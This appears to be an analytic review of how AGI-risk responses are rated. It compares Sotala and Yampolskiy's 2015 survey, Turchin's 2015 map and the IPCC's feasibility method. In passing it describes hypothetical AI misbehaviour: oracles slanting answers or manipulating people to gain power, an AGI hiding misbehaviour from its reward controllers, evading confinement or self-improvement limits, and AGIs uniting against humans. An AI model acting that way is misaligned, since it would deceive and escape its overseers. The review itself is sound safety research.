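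In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, Carey (2025) argues that no single definition of feasibility suits every purpose for which people judge it. Deciding whether someone deserves blame requires asking what would have happened if they had tried, while choosing a strategy also requires estimating how likely they are to try. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters respond better to arguments about its cost than to arguments about human dignity. The voters could respond to arguments about dignity, and perhaps deserve blame if they don't, but it would be irresponsible for the activists to plan as if they will.

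Surveys of responses to AGI risk are mostly for people choosing what to fund, research or support. For them, Carey's argument is a reason to count the chance that a proposal will be adopted. But a government asking what it ought to do should not count its own reluctance against a proposal.

It is harder to say what "we" can do about AGI, because humanity has no way of making decisions as a group. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a procedure for coordinating its members. She does not want to call ending global poverty feasible merely because every country could do its share. Southwood objects that many political questions are about whether a divided group could become a united one. He adds that some institutions may develop gradually, without anyone bringing them about. A rating of a worldwide AI ban should therefore state which governments would have to agree, and how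 much each government's agreement depends on the others'.

Some philosophers also define an outcome as feasible only if people can achieve it without undue costs. Southwood replies that a very costly option may still be the best one available if the alternatives are worse. He also reports a study in which people were reluctant to call costly proposals feasible, but became less reluctant once the researchers made the costs explicit. If the same is true of AI experts, asking them about cost separately might reduce its effect on their answers about feasibility.

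### How the IPCC rates climate responses

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faces a similar problem with its long list of ways to limit global warming. Its 2022 assessment report rates them along six dimensions instead of giving each a single label. Steg, Veldstra and colleagues explain the method in *A method to identify barriers and enablers of implementing climate change mitigation*.

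| Dimension | What assessors consider | An obstacle of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geophysical | Physical limits, materials and land | Dry regions lack the water for hydroelectric power |
| Environmental-ecological | Pollution, water and biodiversity | Growing biomass can worsen water scarcity |
| Technological | Simplicity, readiness and speed of expansion | Most technologies for removing carbon dioxide are immature |
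| Economic | Costs, jobs and growth | Nuclear plants are expensive and risky investments |
| Socio-cultural | Public support, health and fairness | Many people do not want to eat less meat |
| Institutional | Political support and the capacity to administer | Large-scale bioenergy faces legal barriers |

Each dimension has two to four indicators. For every option, assessors judge from the published literature whether each indicator helps the option, hinders it or does both. They mark indicators that do not apply, and use separate codes for limited evidence and no evidence. They state their confidence and note whether their judgement changes with place, scale or time. Bioenergy, for example, becomes less feasible at a very large scale because it competes with food production.

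The IPCC's charts show barriers and enablers separately, so readers can see when a technology is popular but short of materials, which an average would hide. For adaptation to climate change, the IPCC does combine the six dimensions into an overall rating of high, medium or low, but it prints the separate ratings beside it so readers who disagree with the overall rating can see how it was reached.

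The method deliberately leaves out how much an option would reduce emissions. Steg and colleagues say that assessors should ideally choose options with high potential before rating their feasibility. An option could therefore have few barriers and still do little for the climate. The ratings also count effects on health, fairness and wildlife, which are matters of desirability. This makes sense if such effects change how much support an option gets, but it blurs Southwood's distinction between costly and infeasible options.

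An AI version would need different dimensions, since land use has little bearing on a licensing law. The code for "no evidence" would be especially useful because nobody has tested a safeguard on a system far more capable than any in existence, and raters could say so instead of guessing. A word like "marginal" can mean either that a response was studied and found weak or that it has hardly been studied.

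### A chain of four questions

Listing obstacles by dimension does not show how they combine. *Improving Climate Change Mitigation Analysis* (Nielsen, Stern and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a measure's potential, the feasibility of the initiative meant to bring it about, and "behavioral plasticity", roughly how far people would change their behaviour in response. A response to AGI risk also has to meet several conditions, and failing one can be enough to defeat it.

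In this example, a licensing regime for advanced AI succeeds if it controls the risk from nearly all developers, even when systems become far more capable. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Question | Invented probability | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will governments adopt it? | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| If they adopt it, will it work as designed? | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| If it works, will it cover enough developers? | 0.5 | 0.105 |
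| If it covers enough developers, will it still hold for far more capable systems? | 0.5 | 0.0525 |

The chance that licensing succeeds is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.05. Two raters could agree on all four numbers and still reach opposite verdicts. One who considers only whether licensing would work if adopted would look at the 0.7 and call it "promising", while one who considers all four questions would call it "very unlikely".

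The four questions correspond loosely to the earlier notions. Whether a proposal would be adopted is a question of political feasibility, and whether it would work as designed is mostly one of technical feasibility. Coverage and durability determine whether the regime would be sufficient. A forecast of the kind Carey describes includes the chance that governments will try, which Brennan and Southwood's definition leaves out.

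Multiplying is valid only if each probability is conditional on everything before it. Written out, the calculation is

P(success) = P(adopted) × P(works | adopted) × P(covers enough | adopted and works) × P(still holds | adopted, works and covers enough)

Raters who estimate each factor in isolation can set it too high or too low. They may imagine a strict, well-funded regime and give it a 0.7 chance of working, although the version governments would adopt is a weaker compromise with a chance of only 0.4. Using 0.4 lowers the result to 0.03. They may also underestimate a later factor. If a regime has already worked and covered most developers, its regulators are probably competent, and it may be more likely to cope with stronger systems. Raising the last number to 0.8 for this reason, with the others unchanged, gives about 0.08.

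The chain also helps show where more work would do the most good. Raising the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the result from about 0.05 to 0.07, while raising the chance of working as designed from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts it only to 0.06. If both improvements took the same resources, political work would be the better choice. If improving the design took far fewer, it could be more tractable despite its smaller effect.

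Licensing may still be worth attempting even if the result is low. The calculation covers only complete success, and a regime that failed against far more capable systems might still have prevented harm from earlier ones. Lawford-Smith points out that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough. A 5 percent chance of controlling a catastrophic risk could justify a large effort, depending on what the effort requires and what else the same people could do.

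## The verdicts of the 2015 survey and the reasons behind them

Sotala and Yampolskiy end each of the thirteen branches of their survey with a short passage called "our view", in which they assess the proposals they have just described. They give these judgements in prose, without a scale or numbers, and call the analysis preliminary.

These views come from a particular school of thought. In *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a post inviting comments on an early version by Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser, Sotala said that the paper judged proposals from an "SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Sotala reports that he did the vast majority of the writing. MIRI published the 2013 report itself because it was too long for a journal. Two anonymous reviewers commented on the journal version,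 but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not have time to take proper account of Bostrom's major 2014 book on the subject, *Superintelligence*.

### Doing nothing, integration and regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a person could ignore AGI risk completely only if they were confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it would bring no major risk, that hardly any effective work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They think none of these deserves such confidence. Experts disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that their expertise does not seem to help them predict it. One likely cause is the lack of feedback, since a forecaster may have forgotten a prediction by the time anyone can check it. It is therefore unreasonable to be sure either that AGI is near or that it is far away.

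Sotala and Yampolskiy also think early work can be useful. It might show that whole classes of AGI design are unsafe, which people would want to know before investing heavily in them. They reject the view that human extinction would not matter, arguing that much about humanity is worth preserving and that people can improve on the rest without anyone having to die.

This is a good argument against ignoring the risk but a weaker one against giving it low priority. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not devote to unlikely futures. He could hold that view without being confident of any of the four propositions if he thought other problems were more pressing. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that doing nothing could be reasonable if the available responses were too expensive, but they leave cost out of the four propositions and seldom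 weigh it in later verdicts.

The 2015 survey also sets aside proposals to integrate AGIs into society. In support of integration, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that if humans and AGIs lived under laws that both had reason to uphold, people would only need AGIs to respect their property and could worry less about what AGIs valued. Humans might then keep their wealth, just as pensioners keep theirs even though younger people could in principle band together and take it.

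Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with the history of working horses in Britain. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. The horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. AGIs could also ruin people while respecting their property rights, for example by talking them into a series of bad trades.

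Integrating AGIs into society requires strong enforcement. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for humans or narrow AI to police, so other AGIs with safe values would have to do it. In a hard takeoff, a small group of AGIs could take control before gradual integration happened. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that working on creating safe AGIs is better for now, since a good enough design might lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff.

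Sotala and Yampolskiy are "generally supportive" of regulation, although they list more obstacles to it than to almost any other proposal. A single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. AGI needs less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is easier to hide, and nobody has found a clear line between narrow AI and AGI that a law could use. Goertzel and Pitt suggest that governments may not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes it obvious to everyone that AGI is possible. By then, full AGI might be developed before countries could agree on a treaty. Regulation could also fail if developers saw it as a nuisance and followed only the letter of the rules.

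Sotala and Yampolskiy think two considerations outweigh these doubts. Countries have successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and an arms race to build AGI seems to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They also note that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. But they do not say which kind of regulation would work best.

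### Bans and human enhancement

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider relinquishment a viable class of proposals. They say it has many of the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent. They know of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people have given up for good, and see no theoretical reason to expect AGI to be the first.

The writer Bill McKibben had offered precedents for giving up a technology. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs have reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed outlawing more powerful computer hardware, told them he no longer believed a ban could work.

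The words "for good" mean that the verdict applies most clearly to permanent bans. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would have required states to regulate dangerous research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts agreed that there was reason for concern. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss this treaty under regulation, which they support. Weng and colleagues considered a ban that would last until people had found a way to manage the conflict between human and robot values, but Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss it under relinquishment, which they dismiss. The two proposals are similar enough that a reader could conclude either that Sotala and Yampolskiy support a temporary halt or that they dismiss it.

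The 2015 survey is cautiously favourable towards human enhancement. It prefers uploading to other kinds of enhancement because a mind running on a computer would avoid many of the limits of biology. Researchers could record all its relevant activity and change any part of it without surgery. If uploading came before AGI, a group of uploaded safety researchers could run much faster than everyone else and gain years of extra working time. They would need to be very trustworthy, because they would also gain a great deal of power.

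It is unclear whether uploading could come before AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compares uploading to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, and thinks it would be much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy counter that someone who knows nothing about architecture might do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Even if uploads came first, AGIs would probably outperform them in time. Employers might also favour uploads willing to be copied and deleted, which over many copies could change what the upload population valued. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore see uploading as a way to gain time and reduce AGIs' initial advantage.

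### Safeguards for AGIs of limited intelligence

Confinement also provides more time. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a useful first line of defence, but they report a consensus that external constraints would be useless against a truly superintelligent AGI. They suggest developing ready-made confinement software that is cheap and easy to use, because a project that produced AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security. Its AGI might still be limited enough for the software to contain it.

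The survey's recommendation on confinement software is "somewhat cautious" because the software could give developers a false sense of security. A team might run an elementary confinement program and feel that it had done its duty. Confinement is also less reliable when a team adds it to a finished AGI than when the team designs the AGI with confinement in mind. Even then, according to the survey, relying on confinement alone would be risky.

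Sotala and Yampolskiy think Oracle AI could be a useful step towards safe AGIs that act freely, but they doubt that owners would keep an oracle limited to answering questions. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, so no human can approve each decision. A firm that used its AGI only as an adviser would lose money to one that let its AGI trade. Armies face similar pressure. The American military was planning to move from having a person order each robotic attack to having a person supervise and step in if something went wrong.

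An oracle could also gain power without anyone releasing it. As doctors come to trust a computer program that gives medical advice, such as APACHE, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them difficult to challenge, until the program is in effect making the decisions. People who want to avoid blame have a further reason to follow the machine's advice. An oracle's advice would therefore need to be safe, which makes limiting it to answering questions less appealing.

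Motivational weaknesses are likewise judged possibly useful and worth studying, but not something to rely on alone. One is a high discount rate, which makes an AGI care much more about immediate gains than distant ones. If each year of delay halved the value an AGI placed on a gain, a gain ten years away would be worth only 1/2¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of an immediate one. Such an AGI would have little reason to make long-term plans, which would make it more predictable. But it might reach a distant goal through a series of short-term ones, and it might damage humanity's future by neglecting it, as people do when they use up finite resources.

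Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that easily satisfied goals, which Carl Shulman proposed, might give an AGI a reason to hide misbehaviour from the people who control its reward. They also expect that an arms race would tempt developers to loosen or remove motivational weaknesses of any kind.

Enforcement, in which AGIs guard other AGIs, is meant to spare people from having to guard something cleverer than themselves. Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain in which humans check an AGI slightly above their own level, that AGI checks a cleverer one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this replaces the problem of building one safe AI with the possibly harder problem of building many. AGIs that policed one another could also unite against humans if most of them had unsafe goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore give enforcement no separate rating.

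### Giving an AGI safe goals

Sotala and Yampolskiy judge the remaining proposals largely by whether they could preserve what people care about. They rely on the view that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI that respected most of them could still produce a terrible future. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI that doesn't value novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one extremely satisfying experience.

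Fixed ethical rules do badly on this standard. Asimov's three laws are too vague to implement, and once defined precisely, they contradict one another in many situations. All the writers who considered Kant's categorical imperative as a basis for AGI morality found it problematic, although one remained hopeful. Classical utilitarianism fails much as maximising preferences does, because an AGI could follow it by altering people's brains.

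Value learning is the only top-down approach that Sotala and Yampolskiy think properly accounts for the complexity of values. Tim Freeman described an algorithm that watches people's behavior, infers a utility function for them and tries to satisfy everyone's preferences. (A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that a person prefers.) In Daniel Dewey's version, the AGI starts with a probability for each of many utility functions that humans might have and looks for those that best match human preferences.

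But real preferences may not fit any utility function. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. A matching function U would need

U(tea) > U(coffee) > U(water) > U(tea)

which no set of numbers can satisfy. People's desires also change, and they have desires about their desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it, so an AGI that learned only from the addict's behaviour would learn the wrong thing.

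Some researchers want an AGI to work out what people would want under better conditions. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Sotala and Yampolskiy say it remains vague. On one reading, the AGI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would develop as they talked to one another and became wiser. This could take enormous computing power, and the AGI would need to behave safely before it had finished. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate values, with no objective reason to choose one over another.

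Despite these problems, they rate value learning among the most important approaches to work on. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, similarly argues that value learning may be the best hope, but that it raises hard philosophical problems. One is that a system seems to need a further standard to judge whether one supposedly final value is better than another, and it is unclear where that standard would come from. This difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power.

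Sotala and Yampolskiy are much more negative about pure bottom-up methods. They review evolutionary invariants, evolved morality and reinforcement learning, and conclude that "none of these three approaches seems workable". Their general objection is that such methods give people only crude control over an AGI's goals, so good behaviour in tests would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. This is their only objection to evolved morality, which means breeding AGIs and keeping the most moral of each generation.

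Evolutionary invariants are traits that would both survive competition among AGIs and lead them to treat people well. J. Storrs Hall suggested honesty and long planning horizons, among others. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that cooperation is beneficial mainly between parties of similar power. They cite psychological research in which people who felt powerful tended to devalue those with less power and to feel less compassion for them. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore think this approach might fail to ensure even human survival, since AGIs might cooperate with one another and still exploit humans.

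In reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use widely to train their models, an agent tries different actions, receives rewards for some of them and learns which actions bring the most reward. Its goal is to maximise total reward in any way it can. People must therefore ensure that it is rewarded only when it does what they want, and it remains safe only while they can do so. Bill Hibbard had proposed training AGIs to value human happiness in this way, but he withdrew the idea because such an AGI might modify people to be maximally happy against their will.

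*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, one of Sotala and Yampolskiy's sources, raises a different doubt about reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner may seize control of its own reward, but it may also be unable to become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. If so, reinforcement learning would be less dangerous than Sotala and Yampolskiy feared, but it could not be used to build a safe superintelligence.

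Sotala and Yampolskiy put human-like AGI in the same branch of the survey, but they think it might have some promise. An AGI whose mind worked like a person's might learn human values as a person does. They doubt that a copy would be close enough, since a small deviation might produce values that most people would reject. Even an exact copy would have human faults, including the tendency to abuse power. They expect human-like AGI to be less safe than well-executed value learning, but possibly easier to build.

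The 2015 survey says that the AGI Nanny "seems to have promise", but that it is unclear whether anyone could make it work. The Nanny would have to stop other AGIs from taking control, and do so without harming people, so its designers would need to specify its goals precisely. That might be no easier than specifying goals for an AGI with a less limited task.

Formal verification may be even harder. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help it achieve its goals. Proving that a change preserves respect for human values would require expressing those values mathematically. Even a correct proof can mislead if its assumptions do not hold in practice, and attackers have broken deployed versions of communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure for this reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept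 that verifying an AGI's values might be impossible, but say that it "should at least be attempted" because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

### The standards behind the verdicts

Sotala and Yampolskiy say early on that a solution should cover nearly all AGIs and should ideally work in both a hard and a soft takeoff. At least four other standards recur in the reasons they give, though they never list these.

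| Standard | A response it counts against | A response they favour that also has trouble with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respect the complexity of human values | Utilitarianism | Human-like AGI, if the copy is slightly wrong |
| Work in a hard takeoff as well as a soft one | Integration | Regulation, if treaties take too long |
| Keep working as AGIs become more intelligent | Reinforcement learning | Confinement |
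| Cover nearly all developers | Relinquishment | Value learning |
| Survive competitive pressure | Uploading, as a lasting solution | Oracle AI |
| Not depend on another unsolved method | Integration | Formal verification |

Sotala and Yampolskiy treat a response's failure to meet any of the six standards as a reason to doubt it, and they weigh these failures differently from case to case. The standards cannot be minimum requirements, because none of the responses they favour meets all six.

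The verdicts on confinement and reinforcement learning show how much the weight given to an objection matters. Both methods are safe only while people can still control the AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat this as a limitation of confinement, which they still call promising for the medium term, but as a decisive objection to reinforcement learning. The difference makes sense if confinement is a temporary precaution and reinforcement learning is meant to give an AGI its permanent values. But they do not consider whether reinforcement learning might help with AGIs of limited intelligence.

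The survey's treatment of integration raises a similar question. It sets integration aside because integration needs safe AGIs first, yet formal verification also depends on an unsolved problem, stating human values mathematically. A possible defence is that verification would still be useful after that problem was solved, because people would want to check that a self-improving AGI kept its values. The survey suggests that integration, by contrast, would add little, since a good design might be enough by itself.

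But a good design in one laboratory does not make another laboratory's AGI safe, and enforcement within society might restrain the second AGI. The argument against integration is therefore strongest if safe AGIs either come to dominate or spread to nearly every developer. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that research into safe AGI would help make integration possible, so their verdict is closer to postponing integration than to rejecting it.

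The survey does not say how value learning would meet its demand to cover nearly all AGIs. One answer appears in an earlier part, where Nick Tarleton, who finds coherent extrapolated volition promising, lists among its desirable properties that people build only one superintelligent AGI and that it takes control of the world. This would deal with other developers, but it is a much larger commitment than teaching a machine what people value. It would also depend on one team getting everything right before anyone else succeeded.

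Sotala and Yampolskiy also apply the demand for historical precedent unevenly. They reject permanent bans partly because nobody has achieved one for a comparable technology, but nobody has built a safe superintelligence either. History is probably better evidence about politics than about inventions, which are new by definition. Even so, they excuse the low odds of formal verification because it would be so valuable, and a successful ban would be valuable too. They might reply that a failed ban could do harm by driving research into secrecy or into other countries, while a failed attempt at verification would mostly waste effort. James Hughes, whom they cite, argues that outlawing a technology only makes it move elsewhere, but they leave this argument out of their verdict.

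### What "promising" means

Sotala and Yampolskiy use the word "promising" most prominently in their introduction, where they list five responses for the medium term and two for the long term. Their conclusion largely overlaps with this list but differs in places.

| Response | In the introduction's list | In the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Medium term | Could reduce the risk somewhat, but may be infeasible |
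| Human enhancement | Medium term | Might buy time |
| Confinement | Medium term | Helps a cautious team with AGIs of limited intelligence |
| Oracle AI | Medium term | Much the same as confinement |
| Motivational weaknesses | Medium term | Could support confinement and Oracle AI |
| Value learning | Long term | Most reliable, if anyone can make it work |
| Human-like AGI | Long term | Less reliable, but possibly easier to build |
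| Formal verification | Absent | A very important tool for any approach |
| Funding for safety research | Absent | The primary solution |
| AGI Nanny | Absent | Not discussed |

Funding for safety research is the most surprising omission from the introduction's list. In their conclusion, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally agree with those who see it as the primary solution, and they support regulation much more weakly. But they discuss funding under regulation, so the list mentions only "regulation", which a reader might take to mean laws and inspections. They also leave the AGI Nanny out of both summaries, although they say in the passage about it that it "seems to have promise".

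The 2015 survey gives no dates for the medium and long terms. It seems to distinguish them by what AGIs can do. Medium-term responses are for a period when AGIs are still limited enough for people to control from outside, or when uploads could still compete with them. In the long term, people will need to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. The medium term could therefore last for decades in a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, it could end very quickly, so confinement might be useful only briefly, and value learning would have to be ready almost as soon as the first AGI was.

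A proposal can also be called "promising" without being sufficient or likely to succeed. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses could help careful researchers build an AGI, but "are not solutions to the problem of AGI risk". These methods do not stop other people from building unsafe AGIs, and they cannot guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent one. Sotala and Yampolskiy also say that value learning may prove intractable and that practical obstacles may make regulation infeasible.

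Sotala and Yampolskiy consider all the promising responses "worthy of further study", some for the period of limited AGIs and others for the period after it. In this sense, confinement can be promising even though it would fail against a superintelligence, and formal verification is worth attempting even though it may be impossible. They recommend research on confinement rather than reliance on it. Turchin's map of the same year gives many of these proposals one-word labels, which leave no room for such qualifications.

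## Four labels on a 2015 map: no, may be, marginal, promising

Turchin meant his map for quick reference, so he gave many of its boxes a verdict of one or two words and explained these verdicts in a legend. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished his account of the map in July 2015.

| Label | Turchin's definition | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | The method will definitely not work | Probability of success |
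| May be | The method has a small chance of working, such as 1 percent | Probability of success |
| Marginal | The method is useful for a short time or as an extra precaution | Size of the contribution |
| Promising | The method is good enough to deserve more research | Value of research |

Turchin cautions that the ratings are one person's views.

"May be" is the label most likely to mislead. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites research in which people took "maybe" to mean anything from 22 to 89 percent. A reader who skipped the legend could overestimate the chance Turchin had in mind by a factor of 22 or more. They would probably also rank "may be" above "marginal" and conclude that he rated Oracle AI ("may be") more highly than confinement ("marginal").

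### Why the labels do not form a scale

"No" and "may be" can be put in order because both are probabilities. "Marginal" has no fixed place relative to them. One way to compare a long shot with a modest precaution is to calculate

expected reduction in risk = probability of working × reduction if it works

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method has a 1 percent chance of removing the risk entirely, for an expected reduction of 1 percent. A confinement program with a 90 percent chance of cutting the risk by 5 percent has an expected reduction of 4.5 percent, so it is better. But if the program would cut the risk by only half a percent, its expected reduction is 0.45 percent, and the first method is better. Both versions of the program fit Turchin's definition of "marginal".

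"Promising" depends on what research could achieve, so a method can have this label alongside another. For example, someone might agree with Sotala and Yampolskiy that formal verification is worth attempting, but give it a 1 percent chance of success. That person could label it both "may be" and "promising".

One idea on Turchin's map, which he credits to Goertzel, is to catch an AI just as it begins to improve itself dangerously. In IEET's published example, an AI raises its IQ from 50 to 90. It now breaks rules in ways people can observe but is not yet clever enough to hide this, so they can turn it off. Turchin concedes that this would not always work, because some goals become dangerous only at a larger scale. Making a thousand paperclips is safe, but making a billion may not be. The idea fits "marginal" because it is an extra precaution. It would also fit "promising" if people could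 learn through research to recognise the critical moment more reliably.

The legend also has a gap. Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem permanently, and everyone already knows how to carry it out. Its chance is too high for "may be" and its contribution is too large for "marginal". "Promising" fits poorly too, because people only need to use the method. A strong method among Turchin's simple solutions could fall into this gap.

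It is also unclear what counts as "working". In their later article on local and global solutions, Turchin and colleagues describe five possible outcomes. In the worst, at least one human survives, perhaps as an upload or in a "zoo". In the next, a group of people survive and may partly rebuild civilisation. The other three are a world without advanced AI, a world much like today's but with cures for diseases and other benefits, and a world where a superintelligence achieves the greatest possible good for people. They consider only the last three acceptable. A successful ban on AI would produce an acceptable outcome but rule out the best one, so its chance of "working" could be 1 percent or zero, depending on which outcome the rater has in mind.

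### The economist's "marginal"

Turchin's "marginal" describes how useful a method itself would be. Economists use the word for the effect of one more unit, so the marginal value of research on a method is the extra benefit from the next dollar or researcher, which is close to what funders call tractability. If R(x) is the reduction in risk after spending x million dollars on a method, Turchin's label concerns how large R can become, while the economist's marginal value is the slope of R at the current level of spending.

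A response that is "marginal" in Turchin's sense can have a higher marginal value than one that is not. Suppose $1 million would pay for good confinement software, which would cut the risk by 0.5 percent, and further spending on it would achieve nothing. Suppose also that value learning could eventually cut the risk by 40 percent, but the next million would contribute only 0.1 percent. Confinement would be the better use of that million, even though it is "marginal" on Turchin's map. Once someone had paid for the software, the marginal value of more spending would fall to zero, although the software would be just as useful as before.

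A funder who read "marginal" as "poor value for money" could therefore reject the kind of cheap safeguard that Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted someone to develop.

### Thirty labelled boxes

The written labels on the map come to 16 "marginal", 9 "may be" and 5 "promising". Several boxes have no label, and none has "no". (A count of words would miss any verdict that Turchin expressed only through a colour or symbol.)

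| Label | Boxes | Share of labelled boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0 | 0 percent |
| May be | 9 | 30 percent |
| Marginal | 16 | 53 percent |
| Promising | 5 | 17 percent |

So Turchin thought that five in six of the labelled boxes held proposals with little chance of working or limited use. The map may look more hopeful at a glance, because neither "marginal" nor "may be" sounds like a rejection.

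No method on the map is labeled "no", probably more because of how the label is defined than because of optimism. The label requires certainty that a method will fail, which is hard to justify for machines that nobody has built. Someone collecting possible solutions also has little reason to include one he is sure is useless. In practice, "may be" is the lowest label on the map, not a middle grade.

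The blank boxes are harder to interpret. Turchin may have had no opinion, or he may have thought that nobody knew enough to have one. Some boxes may not have needed a rating, since the map also includes general requirements for theories of AI safety, which are not methods. The IPCC avoids this ambiguity by using separate codes for missing evidence and for indicators that do not apply.

The tally also depends on how Turchin divided his material. If he had split one "marginal" box into three, the count would have risen to 18 without his views changing. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to what share of all known methods he favoured.

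### The seven proposals that the survey singled out

Turchin gives a clear "promising" to only one of the seven proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy list as most promising. The last column below translates their verdicts into his labels, which involves some judgement.

| Proposal | Term in the survey | Turchin's label | The survey's verdict in Turchin's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Medium | Marginal | Marginal: reduces the risk somewhat |
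| Human enhancement | Medium | Marginal | Marginal: buys time |
| Confinement | Medium | Marginal | Marginal: a first line of defence |
| Motivational weaknesses | Medium | Marginal | Marginal: a support for other safeguards |
| Oracle AI | Medium | May be | Marginal: a step towards safe AGIs that act freely |
| Value learning | Long | Promising | Promising |
| Human-like architecture | Long | Two different labels | Promising, but less reliable than value learning |

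The wording of the labels gives one clear match in seven, but comparing their meanings gives five, because Sotala and Yampolskiy attach limits to their medium-term proposals that closely resemble Turchin's definition of "marginal". On human enhancement, for instance, they report the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep pace with AGIs for only a couple more decades. Turchin could call that "useful for a short time", although two decades is a long time for a safety project.

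The map therefore largely preserves Sotala and Yampolskiy's distinction between the medium and long term, labeling four of the five medium-term proposals "marginal" and value learning "promising". Regulation fits this pattern least well. They support it mainly to avoid an arms race, and its benefits could last. Preventing an arms race would be more than an extra precaution, so "marginal" matches their modest expectations of regulation better than their reason for supporting it.

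The clearest difference is over oracle AI, which the survey treats much like confinement, while Turchin gives the two different labels. There are good reasons to be pessimistic about oracles. An oracle might slant its answers to get more computing power so that it could answer more accurately. If it aimed to answer as many questions as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy ones. The economist James Miller adds that someone close to death might release even a dangerous AGI, because a small chance of rescue would be better than none.

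But whether Turchin disagrees with the survey about oracles depends on what he thought had a 1 percent chance. The survey reports Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team to build a safe, tool-like oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent other AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy might well accept 1 percent for that ambitious plan, since they say that oracles by themselves are not a solution, but they would reject it as the chance that an oracle would be of any use as a stepping stone.

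### One label for many methods

Even on value learning, the map and the survey match only partly. The survey's section on value learning includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but Turchin lists it separately and labels it "may be". This matters because Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that "value extrapolation approaches" are among the most promising in the long term. Turchin agrees with them about value learning in general but appears to give its best-known example only a small chance.

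He may have been right to separate them, because methods under this heading can fail for different reasons, which a single label would hide. Goertzel and Pitt proposed "coherent blended volition", in which AGIs would work with people to discover which values they wanted carried out. They modeled it on a method that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa, in which people with opposing views explored possible futures together until they found one that everyone could live with. Blended volition would need much less computing power than extrapolated volition, but it would fail in a hard takeoff if the AGIs took control before people had taught them.

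Motivational weaknesses raise the same problem, but here Turchin is more optimistic than Sotala and Yampolskiy. He marks the group "marginal" but labels limits on self-improvement, which the survey includes in that group, "promising". In IEET's version of his account, he compares such limits to regulating the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI might treat a limit as another problem to solve, or make a copy of itself without the limit. They expect such limits to help only with less sophisticated AGIs, which is close to the definition of "marginal".

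Turchin lists restricting self-improvement among his own contributions, so he may have judged it more generously than other people's ideas. The survey already included one such limit, Goertzel and Pitt's requirement to consult humans. Turchin's proposal to limit self-improvement "in various ways" is broader, and he may have had stronger limits in mind.

Human-like architecture appears in boxes with two different labels, which may be consistent because the phrase covers very different designs. The survey's examples include neural networks that would learn moral principles too complex to write down as rules, and systems that would pass through stages of moral development as people do. Another is LIDA, in which small specialised programs compete for the system's attention. Some of these programs would look for morally relevant facts, and the system would behave well only as long as the right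 coalitions of programs kept winning. Sotala and Yampolskiy give all these designs a single rating. Comparing it with Turchin's requires choosing one of his boxes, and whether the two ratings agree may depend on which box is chosen.

Confinement is just as varied. Developers could ask an AGI only questions that humans could eventually answer for themselves, or wipe its memory after each job. They could set traps by leaving tempting resources in forbidden places to see whether it took them, or put it in a virtual world inside another virtual world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed several of these methods and concluded that nested virtual worlds were not very promising. A rater could agree with them and still think well of the traps, but could not record both judgments with a single "marginal" label for confinement as a whole.

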